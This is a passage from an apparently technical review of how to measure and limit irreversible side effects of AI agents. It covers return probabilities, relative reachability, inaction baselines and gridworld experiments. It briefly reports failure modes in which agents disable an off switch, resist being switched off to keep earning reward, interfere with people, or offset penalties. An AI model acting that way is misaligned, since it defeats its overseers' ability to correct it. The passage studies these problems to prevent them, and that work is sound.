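Small errors can add up when a tolerance is measured from the box's latest position. Suppose the robot borrows the box every day and always leaves it within 2 mm of where it found it that morning. After 50 days the box may be 10 cm from where it started, although every return passed. Measuring from a fixed mark prevents this. Groups also prevent drift, but they can reject a small shift and accept a much larger one. If "the same place" means "on the same floor tile", a shift of 1 mm across a joint fails while a shift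 of 20 cm within the tile passes.

### A restored file

The same action can count as reversed or not, depending on which differences matter. Suppose an agent archives a file and later restores it with every character intact. The table shows whether the archiving counts as reversed if the restored file differs from the original in its modification time, its location on the disk, or who is allowed to open it.

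| What "the same state" covers | New modification time | New location on disk | Wider readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| contents | restored | restored | restored |
| contents and permissions | restored | restored | not restored |
| contents, permissions and modification time | not restored | restored | not restored |
| the whole disk, bit for bit | not restored | not restored | not restored |

Different people need different rows. An author who wants the text back may be happy with the top one. A company with confidential files also needs the permissions restored, though resetting them doesn't undo what the extra readers have learned. In a legal dispute over when someone last edited a contract, the modification time may be the only thing that matters. An investigator looking for traces of older, deleted files cares about the disk layout, because the restored copy may have overwritten those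 traces.

The return probability depends on which features of the file must be restored. Suppose that restoring the file always sets its modification time to the current time, and that the agent can't change this. If only the contents count, the return probability after archiving is 0.98, as before, so archiving satisfies a constraint that requires a return probability of at least 0.95. If the modification time counts too, the return probability is 0 and archiving violates the constraint.

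### Do values come back in through the abstraction?

One objection is that the abstraction brings back the value judgements that a rule against irreversible actions was meant to avoid. The finest possible grouping makes every action irreversible, while the coarsest, which puts all states in one group, makes every action reversible, including the deletion of every copy. The line between safe and unsafe actions therefore depends on which grouping is chosen between these extremes, and that choice is a judgement about what matters. If the state of a forest is defined as its number of trees, for example, an agent can fell an ancient wood, plant as many seedlings, and count as having restored it. A developer who wants a system to pass also has a motive to choose a coarse grouping.

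The objection is right that value judgements are still involved. The usual reply is that they always were, and that now they are at least written down. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. They also want people to be able to audit the model or monitor it while the system runs. An outsider can read "modification times do not count" and dispute it, which is much harder when the same judgement is encoded only in a trained network's weights.

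The abstraction also keeps an advantage over a list of harms because it specifies which differences matter, not which actions might cause them. Once it includes permissions, the check covers every way in the world model that a file could become readable to more people.

But an audit is better at catching bad entries than missing ones. A reviewer of the forest model sees an accurate count of trees and has to notice unprompted that their age is missing. It helps to start from a detailed description and require the designers to write down why they ignore each difference. Too much detail then causes false alarms, which somebody will complain about, whereas a difference that was never in the model causes no alarm.

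## How can recoverability be stated with probabilities, deadlines and costs?

Once we have declared which differences matter, we know what an agent has to return to, but we still have to specify how likely the return must be, how soon it must happen and how much it may cost. Moldovan and Abbeel worked out the likelihood requirement for agents that explore a partly known world, such as a rover on unfamiliar ground.

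### Recall at an unknown time

The agent sets out from a home state $s_0$ and follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$. At some time $T$ the operator recalls it, and it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy then brings the agent home with probability at least δ:

$$\exists \pi_r:\quad E_{\beta}\,E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big] \ge \delta$$

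The innermost term is the probability of getting home from $S_T$, the state at the time of recall, because $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it never does. The next term averages over the states the agent might be in at that time. The outermost term averages over the agent's belief $\beta$, which assigns a probability to each possible set of transition probabilities $P$. In the main version, the operator recalls the agent with the same small probability $1-\gamma$ at every step, but $T$ can also be a fixed number.

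In the archive example the transition probabilities are known, so the average over $\beta$ drops out. Suppose the agent archives the documents, waits $k$ times and is then due to return. The backup has survived the waits with probability $0.99^k$, and restoring it succeeds with probability 0.98, so the return probability is

$$0.98 \times 0.99^k$$

This is 0.951 after three waits and 0.941 after four. With δ at 0.95, the agent may plan to wait three times but not four.

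These figures are forecasts made at the moment of archiving. An agent that checked only its present state before each wait would get 0.98 every time and could keep waiting until the backup failed.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give counterexamples to three definitions that look more natural than theirs. All three carry over to the archive.

Safety is a property of policies because it depends on how often the agent takes a risk. The policy "archive, wait three times, then restore" is safe at the 0.95 level, while "archive, then wait forever" loses the documents with certainty. Both use state C and the action of waiting, so a designer who lists the safe states and actions and bans the rest cannot permit the first policy and exclude the second.

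The formula fixes a single return policy before it averages over models, because a way back may exist in every model the agent considers possible without the agent knowing which one to take. Suppose one of two commands restores the archive and the other destroys it, and the agent gives each command a probability of 0.5 of being the one that restores it. In either case some return policy works with certainty, but the agent has to pick a command without knowing which case it is in, so its choice works with probability 0.5.

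Averaging the models first causes a different error. Suppose the agent thinks the restore command is equally likely to always work or never work, and that a failed attempt does no harm. In the average model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so an agent that keeps trying recovers the documents with probability 1. The correct probability is 0.5, because if the command fails once, it will fail every time.

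The formula also has a gap, because it averages over the time of recall. Suppose the operator recalls the agent with probability 0.1 per step. An agent that waits in H for 28 steps and deletes everything on the next one is 0.95-safe, because the operator recalls it before the deletion with probability 0.953. A verifier can close the gap by requiring the agent to meet the threshold for each possible recall time separately.

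### A stricter constraint that a computer can handle

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. Their proof turns a logical formula into a maze where each passage is open only if a particular true-or-false variable has the right value. The agent doesn't know the values, and it has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment of values makes the formula true. An efficient test for safety would therefore also be an efficient way to check whether the formula can be satisfied.

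They get around this with a stricter condition. It uses the average model after all, but adds a penalty wherever the agent is unsure of the transition probabilities:

$$\sigma_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} E_{\beta}\big[\min(0,\ P_{s,a,s'} - E_{\beta}[P_{s,a,s'}])\big]$$

The penalty is zero for an action whose effects the agent knows exactly, and becomes more negative as uncertainty grows. The first of two steps finds the best return policy in the average model, with a reward of 1 for getting home and the penalty $\sigma$ for each action on the way. This policy's value from any state is a lower bound on the true return probability. The second step finds the outbound policy that explores most while keeping that bound at δ or above. Both steps are standard MDP problems that linear programming can solve.

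For the restore command that either always or never works, the penalty is −0.5. The value $v$ of repeated attempts satisfies

$$v = -0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5\,v$$

so $v = 0$, although the true return probability is 0.5. The bound errs in the right direction, but by a lot. Moldovan and Abbeel found that in their own grid worlds the penalty was twice as large as necessary. Halving it here gives exactly 0.5.

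In those grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of neighbouring squares. In one layout, the agent can return after a step east for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square. It doesn't take the step when δ is 1, but does when δ is low enough. In randomly generated worlds, agents with the safety constraint uncovered more of the map than agents without it, which got stuck early.

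The same happened in a simulation that used real terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. It explored for 15,000 steps, and Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much it learned by how far the entropy, or uncertainty, of its height map fell.

| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
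| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover whose constraint used the average model without the penalty also got stuck, even at a level of 0.98. At a level of 1, safe exploration was impossible. The safety constraint helped exploration here because the terrain was full of traps and a trapped rover can't gather more information. On terrain without traps, the constraint would only slow the rover down.

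### Deadlines and budgets

δ-safety puts no limit on how long the return takes. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter variant that requires it within a fixed horizon. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define a matching quantity for single actions: the *degree of reversibility within K steps* is the highest probability, over all policies, of being back in the earlier state within $K$ steps. A deadline rules out the slow backup system whose hourly attempts each succeed with probability 0.001. That system meets a threshold of 0.95 only if the deadline is at least 2,995 hours, or about 125 days.

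A cost limit can cap either the expected cost or the chance of a large bill. Suppose one recovery firm always charges £100, and another charges nothing in 99 cases out of 100 and £5,000 in the remaining one. The second firm's expected cost is £50, so it passes a limit of £80 on expected cost, while the first firm fails. Under a limit of "at most a 0.5% chance of paying more than £1,000", the first firm passes and the second fails. The expected cost still puts an upper bound on the chance of a large bill, because the chance of paying more than $b$ is at most the expected cost divided by $b$. For the second firm and a bill of £1,000, that bound is 5%, while the true chance is 1%.

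Whether to limit the average cost or the probability of a high cost depends on who pays. A company that makes thousands of recoveries can use a limit on average cost, but a person who makes only one and can't afford £5,000 needs a limit on the probability of a cost that high. A cost limit also needs a minimum success probability, because a return policy that gives up at once has a very low expected cost.

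The limits also have to hold for the same return policy. Suppose a courier can bring an offline copy tomorrow for £900, while a download takes ten days and costs £20. Each policy satisfies one half of "within two days and for under £100", and a verifier that checked the halves separately would pass the action, although no policy satisfies both. With a set of acceptable states $G$, a deadline $k$ and a budget $b$, the requirement is

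$$\max_{\pi_r} P\big(\text{reach } G \text{ within } k \text{ steps and at a cost of at most } b\big) \ge \delta$$

### Returning to a set

Returning to any state in a set is easier than returning to a single home state, but this leaves open which states the agent may pass through on the way. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), an agent may enter a new state only if it can classify the state as safe, reach it from the states it already knows to be safe, and return to those states by a safe route. The agent doesn't know in advance which states are safe, so it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unmeasured values from nearby measurements and quantifies the uncertainty of each estimate.

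They also tested this on Martian terrain, in an area of 120 by 70 metres where the rover had to avoid steep slopes. Within 525 measurements, it explored over 80% of the ground it could safely reach. When they dropped the requirement that the rover have a way back, it quickly reached a place with no safe route to its next target. When they kept that requirement but ignored the slopes, it crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move, which shows that an agent that can always get back can still do damage on the way.

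Turchetta and colleagues assume that each move has only one possible outcome. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the idea to moves with random outcomes by keeping only states from which the agent has some chance of returning and no chance of leaving the safe region. The expected time to return is then finite, but it can still be months, as with the slow backup. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) computes the largest set of states from which a car can recover, and an edited driving policy that recovers as quickly as possible.

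The agent must also be able to stay in the set once it gets there. A skidding car can cross its own lane without being able to stay in it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) therefore requires that, with high probability, the system return within $N$ steps to a set where a backup policy can keep it indefinitely.

### Learning the way back

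When no model is available, the agent can try to learn its return probability from experience. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together, one to do the task and one to undo it. Training the reset policy also produces an estimate of how well a reset would go after any proposed action. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, this is an estimate of the probability that the reset will succeed. When it falls below a threshold, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over.

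In a small grid world, raising this threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening training. A simulated arm that pushed a puck reached the same reward as standard training with half as many manual resets, and a simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many. But Eysenbach and colleagues note that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all failures as equally bad, whether a robot breaks a wine glass or pushes a block out of reach.

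Grinsztajn and colleagues avoid learning a reset policy. They take pairs of states from recorded runs, shuffle them, and train a classifier to tell which came first. If one state always precedes the other, the change between them is probably irreversible. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where a player can push a box into a corner and never get it out, an agent penalized for actions the classifier rated as probably irreversible solved all 1,000 levels. In a small world where walking on grass spoils the grass, an agent that rejected such actions never stepped on the grass during training, though it learned the task more slowly.

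They also prove that their score is at least half the probability that the agent's current policy returns, so a score of 0.1 implies a return probability of at most 0.2. A high score does not imply that return is likely. The bound can therefore give a verifier evidence that an action is irreversible, but not the more useful evidence that it is recoverable. It also applies to exact scores, which a trained classifier only approximates.

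Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, estimate the probability of return within $K$ steps by counting, and add a rollback that restores the agent's previous state after a bad step. Falls in a cliff-walking task dropped by more than 99.8%. Their own tests identify the rollback as the part that matters. It works by resetting the agent's state in the program, so it assumes an undo command that may not exist outside a simulator.

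*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) is the most demanding test so far. It uses simulated tasks in which the researchers can vary how much of the environment is a trap, and it pairs each task with a version in which the agent can escape the same trap. To label a state, they save the simulation and search for a way back. Finding one proves that it exists, but the search can also miss one. As the researchers made more of the environment a trap, methods that learn without outside resets, including those of Eysenbach and of Sorstkins, got stuck more often, but they never got stuck in the escapable versions.

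Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shield that overrides the agent when the estimated return probability is too low. In a navigation task with a small trap, the shield cut the share of runs that ended stuck from 63% to 0%. With a larger trap, the share fell only from 89% to 88% because the learned recovery policy failed. A shield with access to the true labels still kept every run out of the larger trap. In another task, where a robot arm had to stop a cube from sliding off a table, the shield predicted falls almost perfectly. In the hardest setting, the cube still fell in 95% of runs, even with the true labels, because the arm couldn't reach around to block it. An accurate estimate therefore helps only while the agent still has an action that keeps the return probability high.

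### Why a limit on each action doesn't limit the total risk

Suppose the agent archives and restores the documents 100 times. Each archiving leaves a return probability of 0.98 and passes a limit of 0.95. The probability that all 100 rounds succeed is

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

If the limit of 0.95 applied to the whole series, the agent could do two rounds (0.960) but not three (0.941). To do 100 rounds, it would need a return probability of about 0.9995 per round.

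Shaik and Venkataraman state the general rule that if the risk of getting permanently stuck never falls below some fixed positive value per step, the chance of avoiding it forever is zero. Baumann and colleagues show how an average can hide this risk. Their delivery robot earns about 89 points per trip on a direct route and 80 on a safe one, but each direct trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot, so its chance of surviving 100 direct trips is about 37%.

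Methods that replan at every step are prone to the same problem. The algorithm of Moldovan and Abbeel takes the agent's current state as its new home each time, so a threshold that holds for every plan guarantees little about the whole journey. Turchetta and colleagues prove a bound for an entire run, but in their experiments they used a looser setting that aims for safety per measurement. They did this because each step beyond known ground uses up part of what they call the "probability budget" and the full guarantee makes the rover very cautious.

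The work on recovery-based shielding makes that budget explicit. It gives each step $t$ its own permitted risk $\epsilon_t$ and requires

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \epsilon_t = \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the total permitted risk. A budget of 5% over 100 steps allows 0.05% for each. For a system with no planned end, the shares have to shrink. If the first action gets 2.5% and each later one gets half the share of the one before, the total never exceeds 5%, but the tenth action may carry a risk of only about 0.005%.

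Adding the risks gives a valid upper bound on the probability of any failure, whether or not the rounds fail independently. Multiplying success probabilities assumes that they do. If the 2% in the archive example were instead the chance that the restore command never works, all 100 rounds would succeed with probability 0.98, because the rounds would either all succeed or all fail.

A practical system by Kang and colleagues gives a sequence of undo steps the score of its weakest step. The scores express a human curator's confidence and are not measured probabilities. If they were probabilities, this method would overstate the chance that a sequence of independent steps works. Ten such steps at 0.98 each would score 0.98, but the chance that all ten work is about 0.82.

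### Who sets the threshold

In most of this work, whoever builds or runs the system chooses the threshold. Moldovan and Abbeel leave it to the user, as do Shaik and Venkataraman. Kang and colleagues set theirs at 0.80. Grinsztajn and colleagues say it should depend on the task, since a stuck robot is a nuisance but a risk to people may call for no tolerance at all.

A user can reasonably accept a 5% risk to their own drafts. The same choice is harder to justify when the folder belongs to a whole department, or when the user gains from the action and somebody else bears the loss. The Mars results show how tempting it can be to accept more risk. Lowering the required probability of getting home from 0.98 to 0.70 let the rover learn 4.7 times as much, but raised the permitted chance of not getting home from 2% to 30%. Because of this temptation, the AI system shouldn't be able to change δ itself.

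Changing δ doesn't always require a new return policy. *RECREG* (2026) proves that, for safety rules a simple automaton can check, one policy is as safe as possible at every level of permitted risk, so changing the level changes only which states count as safe. This makes it practical to let the people affected choose δ late or revise it.

A total budget also needs an owner who can see every agent that draws on it. If 1,000 users each allow their agent a 5% risk of permanent loss, together they accept up to 50 expected losses, though no user has decided that 50 is acceptable. If all the agents rely on the same backup service, the losses may also happen on the same day.

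## How can one measure the options that an action destroys?

A limit on the return probability only helps while return is still possible. If an agent breaks one vase in a room of a hundred, its chance of returning the room to its original state drops to 0 and stays there however many of the other 99 it breaks. A penalty based on that chance gives the agent no reason to stop, a fault that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues call *magnitude insensitivity*. Their paper *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018; revised in 2019 as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*) proposed a measure that keeps rising as the agent destroys more.

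### From one destination to all of them

The calculation starts with the reachability of every state from every other. Each state has a reachability of 1 from itself. For two different states $x$ and $y$, reachability depends on what the agent could reach one step later:

$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_a \sum_z p(z \mid x,a)\, R(z;y)$$

The sum averages over the states $z$ to which an action might lead, the maximum picks the best action, and $\gamma_r$ is the discount factor. Without discounting ($\gamma_r = 1$), the equation needs starting values. For the archive example it becomes $R(X;H) = R(X;H)$, which any number satisfies. Setting all unknown values to 0 and applying the equation repeatedly gives the correct answer, 0.

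*Unreachability*, the deviation used earlier to penalize archiving and deleting, needs only one of these values, the reachability of the baseline state $s'$ from the current state $s$:

$$d_{UR}(s;s') = 1 - R(s;s')$$

*Relative reachability* uses all of them. For each state $y$ in the model, it takes the amount by which $y$ is harder to reach from the current state than from the baseline, and averages these losses over all states:

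$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\ 0\big)$$

Because of the maximum with 0, only losses count, so a gain in one place can't cancel a loss in another. Krakovna and colleagues contrast relative reachability with *empowerment*, a measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states. If an agent destroys one object and puts another in its place, its empowerment may not change, but relative reachability still counts the loss of every state that contained the first object. An ordinary distance between states is the same in both directions, so it would penalize an agent for saving a vase as much as for breaking it.

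Krakovna and colleagues consider a room with two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so relative reachability without discounting is 2/4, or 0.5. If it then breaks the second vase, it can no longer reach three of the four states, and the measure rises to 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

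The same calculation for more vases gives a less reassuring result. Each broken vase halves the number of arrangements the agent can still reach, so after $k$ broken vases the measure is

$$1 - 2^{-k}$$

After ten vases it is 0.999, and the other ninety can add less than 0.001 between them. The measure does distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but only as 0.5 against almost 1, and an agent that has already broken ten has very little reason to spare the rest. (Giving some states more weight than others could change this.)

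For the archive example, with H as the baseline and no discounting, the reachabilities are as follows.

| Target state | From H | From C, after archiving | From X, after deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (documents in place) | 1 | 0.98 | 0 |
| C (one backup) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X (nothing left) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Unreachability of H** | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| **Relative reachability** | 0 | 0.007 | 0.67 |

The agent can reach X from C with certainty because the backup will eventually fail if the agent keeps waiting. Archiving therefore reduces reachability by 0.02 for one of the three targets, while deleting makes two of them unreachable. Deletion scores 50 times as high as archiving on unreachability and 100 times as high on relative reachability.

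For large or continuous worlds, where an exact return may be impossible, Krakovna and colleagues define a version that gives partial credit of $e^{-\delta}$ for a state at distance $\delta$ from the target. Someone has to choose how to measure that distance, and the choice affects the credit. For a box 2 mm from its place, the credit is 0.14 if $\delta$ is in millimetres and 0.82 if it is in centimetres.

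Discounting accounts for how long it takes to reach a state but not for what it costs, so a state one very expensive step away counts as almost fully reachable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for such costs.

### What to compare the outcome with

Both measures need a baseline. In the archive example, the choice of baseline hardly matters at first, because documents in H stay there if the agent does nothing. Where other people and processes also change the world, a poorly chosen baseline gives the agent bad incentives.

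The simplest baseline is the *starting state*. Suppose a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who is about to eat it, and the agent's task has nothing to do with either. Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. The agent is penalized for this loss even though it didn't cause it, so it has a reason to take the sushi away, which is called *interference*. In the archive example, an agent that lets a colleague delete her own documents incurs a penalty of 0.67 per step, while an agent that locks her out of the folder incurs none.

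Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned this into an exact definition. Take away the reward for the task, so that the agent receives only the term that is supposed to prevent side effects. Let $W_{\pi}(s_0)$ be the expected discounted total that policy $\pi$ then collects from the initial state, and let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy does better than the baseline policy:

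$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent without a task should have no reason to depart from the baseline policy. If the world model is small enough, a verifier can test this by computing the best possible score without a task and comparing it with the baseline policy's score.

The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Computing this baseline requires simulating what would have happened, whereas the starting state is usually known.

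Its fault is *offsetting*. A vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken by now, so after collecting its reward, the agent can bring the world closer to the baseline by putting the vase back on the belt.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, it will stay off by default, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The agent also gains nothing by interfering with the sushi.

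But a baseline that moves forward at every step can miss *delayed effects*. If the agent drops a vase from a high-rise, the vase is still intact one step later. When it breaks at a later step, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that step, so the agent never receives a penalty.

### Looking ahead with inaction rollouts

The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. Write $I^k(s)$ for the state that $k$ steps of inaction lead to from $s$. Instead of the reachability of $y$ at the present moment, the measure uses a weighted average over the future:

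$$RV_y(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R\big(I^k(s);y\big)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far into the future the average extends, and is separate from the $\gamma_r$ used for reachability. The measure compares this average from the current state with the average from the baseline state. In the high-rise example, only the rollout from the current state contains a broken vase, so the agent receives the penalty as it lets go.

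Krakovna and colleagues write the rollout as a recursive formula for a deterministic world, where inaction leads from each state to exactly one next state. In the archive example, waiting in C can lead to C or X. The natural extension is to take the expected value over these outcomes. After $k$ steps of waiting, the backup still exists with probability $0.99^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no discounting of reachability

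$$RV_H(C) = 0.1 \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.9^k \times 0.98 \times 0.99^k = \frac{0.098}{1 - 0.891} \approx 0.899$$

By the same method, $RV_C(C) \approx 0.917$ and $RV_X(C) = 1$. From H all three values are 1, because waiting in H changes nothing. The average loss after archiving is

$$\frac{0.101 + 0.083 + 0}{3} \approx 0.061$$

This is about nine times the 0.007 without a rollout, because it includes the decay of an unattended backup. The score for deletion stays at 0.67. The gap narrows when the measure looks further ahead, with archiving scoring about 0.34 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.61 at $\gamma = 0.999$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the score for archiving approaches that of deletion, since a backup that nobody restores is certain to fail eventually.

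The penalty can depend on whether the verifier averages over outcomes before or after comparing them with the baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review *Low-impact agency*, note that the baseline state is a random variable when the world involves chance. Suppose the agent waits in C, the backup happens to fail, and the verifier compares the result with a separate simulation of waiting in which the backup survived. The agent then receives a penalty of 0.66 even though it did what the baseline prescribes. If the verifier first averages over the possible outcomes for both the agent and the baseline, the penalty is 0.

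Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a more serious version of this problem. In a chaotic world, moving at all may change next month's weather, so comparing single courses of events shows large differences after every action. The agent then does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty enough to let it act, it may cause damage. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the agent.

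A rollout also assumes that the agent never acts again, which may be false. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, where the rollout includes the take-off but the agent can't plan its landing. An agent that archives the documents and intends to restore them one step later still incurs a penalty of 0.061, mostly for decay that its plan would avoid. Lindner and colleagues propose simulating the agent's own policy instead. That would be more accurate, but the penalty for an action would depend on what the agent does afterwards, and a verifier would have to trust that the agent follows its plan.

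### The Sushi, Vase and Box experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in three small gridworlds. Sushi and Vase are the two conveyor-belt situations above. Box is the gridworld from Leike and colleagues in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent earned a reward of 50 for reaching the goal in Sushi and Box, and for taking the vase off the belt in Vase. In Box it also lost 1 for each step, which made the short route that pushes the box into a corner more attractive.

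The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It began by choosing actions at random, did so less often over the first 9,000 episodes, and followed its best estimates for the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds. The researchers scored behaviour with a separate performance function that the agent never saw. In Box, for example, Leike and colleagues had set this function to deduct 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. Scores are reported on a common scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired behaviour.

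The table shows which combinations of measure and baseline led to the desired behaviour. "Losses only" is the formula for relative reachability given above. "Gains too" is a variant that penalizes any difference in reachability, including an increase.

| World | Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | unreachability | yes | yes | yes |
| Sushi | relative reachability | no | yes | yes |
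| Vase | unreachability, discounted | yes | no | yes |
| Vase | unreachability, undiscounted | yes | yes | yes |
| Vase | relative reachability, discounted | yes | no | yes |
| Vase | relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | yes | yes | yes |
| Vase | relative reachability, undiscounted, gains too | yes | no | yes |
| Box | unreachability | no | no | no |
| Box | relative reachability | yes | yes | yes |

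In Sushi, relative reachability with the starting state as baseline scored 0 because the agent took the sushi off the belt. Unreachability with the same baseline avoided this, but *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these experiments, says this was arguably for the wrong reason. The agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and taking the sushi couldn't reduce it.

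In Vase, the combinations that failed did so because the agent took the vase off the belt and then put it back to offset the penalty. Taking the vase off is reversible, so an undiscounted measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize it, and the agent has nothing to offset. Discounting counts a delay as a loss, and the states in which the vase is broken take longer to reach once it is off the belt. That small loss was enough to cause the offsetting.

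In Box, the unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline. Since neither route allows an exact return, both receive the full penalty and the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability, which penalizes the corner more heavily, scored close to 1 with every baseline.

A better baseline can thus cure interference and offsetting, but no baseline cures magnitude insensitivity, which comes from the measure itself. Relative reachability behaved as desired in all three worlds with the stepwise inaction baseline. It also did so with the inaction baseline, provided that it was undiscounted and counted only losses. (That last choice had a drawback in another test, where agents penalized only for losses disabled an off switch.)

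The results in the table are weaker evidence for the penalties than they may seem. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so these two worlds mainly test whether a penalty does harm. Box, where an agent with no penalty scored 0, was the only world in which relative reachability prevented damage that would otherwise have happened. The researchers also tried eight values of the penalty's weight, from 0.1 to 300, for each penalty in each world, and kept the one that scored best on the hidden performance function. A designer who had such a function in practice could train the agent on it directly. The agents also had a perfect model of what inaction would lead to, and the exact measure compares all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

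### Delayed effects that the task requires

Stepwise inaction, even with rollouts, has a problem with tasks that require the agent to set a delayed side effect in motion, and none of the three worlds contains such a task. Krakovna and colleagues showed the problem in 2020 with an agent that has to go to a shop. It must open the front door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts the broken vase, so the agent receives a penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no further reason to prevent it.

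Archiving works in the same way. The agent incurs a penalty of 0.061 when it archives the documents. From then on, the stepwise baseline is an agent that waits in C, so waiting incurs no penalty. Neither does restoring the documents, because that improves the prospects of reaching both H and C. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to restore them before the backup fails. With H as a fixed baseline, the agent incurs 0.007 for every step in C and 0.67 for every step in X, and it has to restore the documents to stop the penalties.

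For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends comparing with inaction from the start, although the 2019 version favoured stepwise inaction. This change brings offsetting back. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) argued that offsetting isn't always bad, since closing the door undoes a side effect, whereas putting the vase back on the belt undoes the task. She proposed using the task reward to distinguish the two. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is intact, not just once for taking it off the belt, it has a reason to leave the vase alone. Where that isn't possible, the designer can restart the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward.

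Lindner and colleagues doubt that the task reward can be relied on to prevent offsetting. A reward large enough to do so may also make the agent ignore other side effects of the finished task. Many tasks have no clear point of completion, and an agent that keeps earning rewards for a finished task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting an unsolved problem and suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of the task from everything else. Naiff and Goel add that undoing a recent change is often helpful, but reversing an old one can do severe harm because other people may have made decisions that depend on it.

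### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that "doing nothing" is well defined and reasonably harmless. Krakovna and colleagues criticize their own baseline for this assumption. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car destroys no options, so the agent receives no penalty for it. A better default would be to follow the road, but that is hard to define without referring to the task. Comparing with inaction from the start doesn't always help, because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, the car is already moving in the starting state if the agent takes over from a human driver.

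Krakovna and colleagues replied in 2020 that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action, and that if the default is bad, the agent didn't cause it. This argument is convincing for a bystander but much less so for an agent already in charge. If an agent's job includes renewing the subscription for the backup service, doing nothing lets the backup lapse, but this neglect counts as having no effect when measured against that default.

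It is also unclear what inaction means for a system without a "do nothing" action. Krakovna's talk slides (Future of Life Institute, 2019) list how to define it outside toy environments as an open question. One alternative is to ask what would happen if a human took over. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy in which the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human. For the car, this would change the baseline from a crash to ordinary driving, but a verifier would then need a model of the human driver.

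Another option is to agree on the baseline in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of agents' actions, compares each action with a null action that a contract can specify. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities for a listed part of the outside world, such as a database or a financial ledger, and the agent can't reverse the change on its own within agreed limits on time and cost. A verifier can apply this definition. For the backup subscription, the contract could make renewal the default.

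## Can attainable utility and future-task measures serve as constraints a verifier can check?

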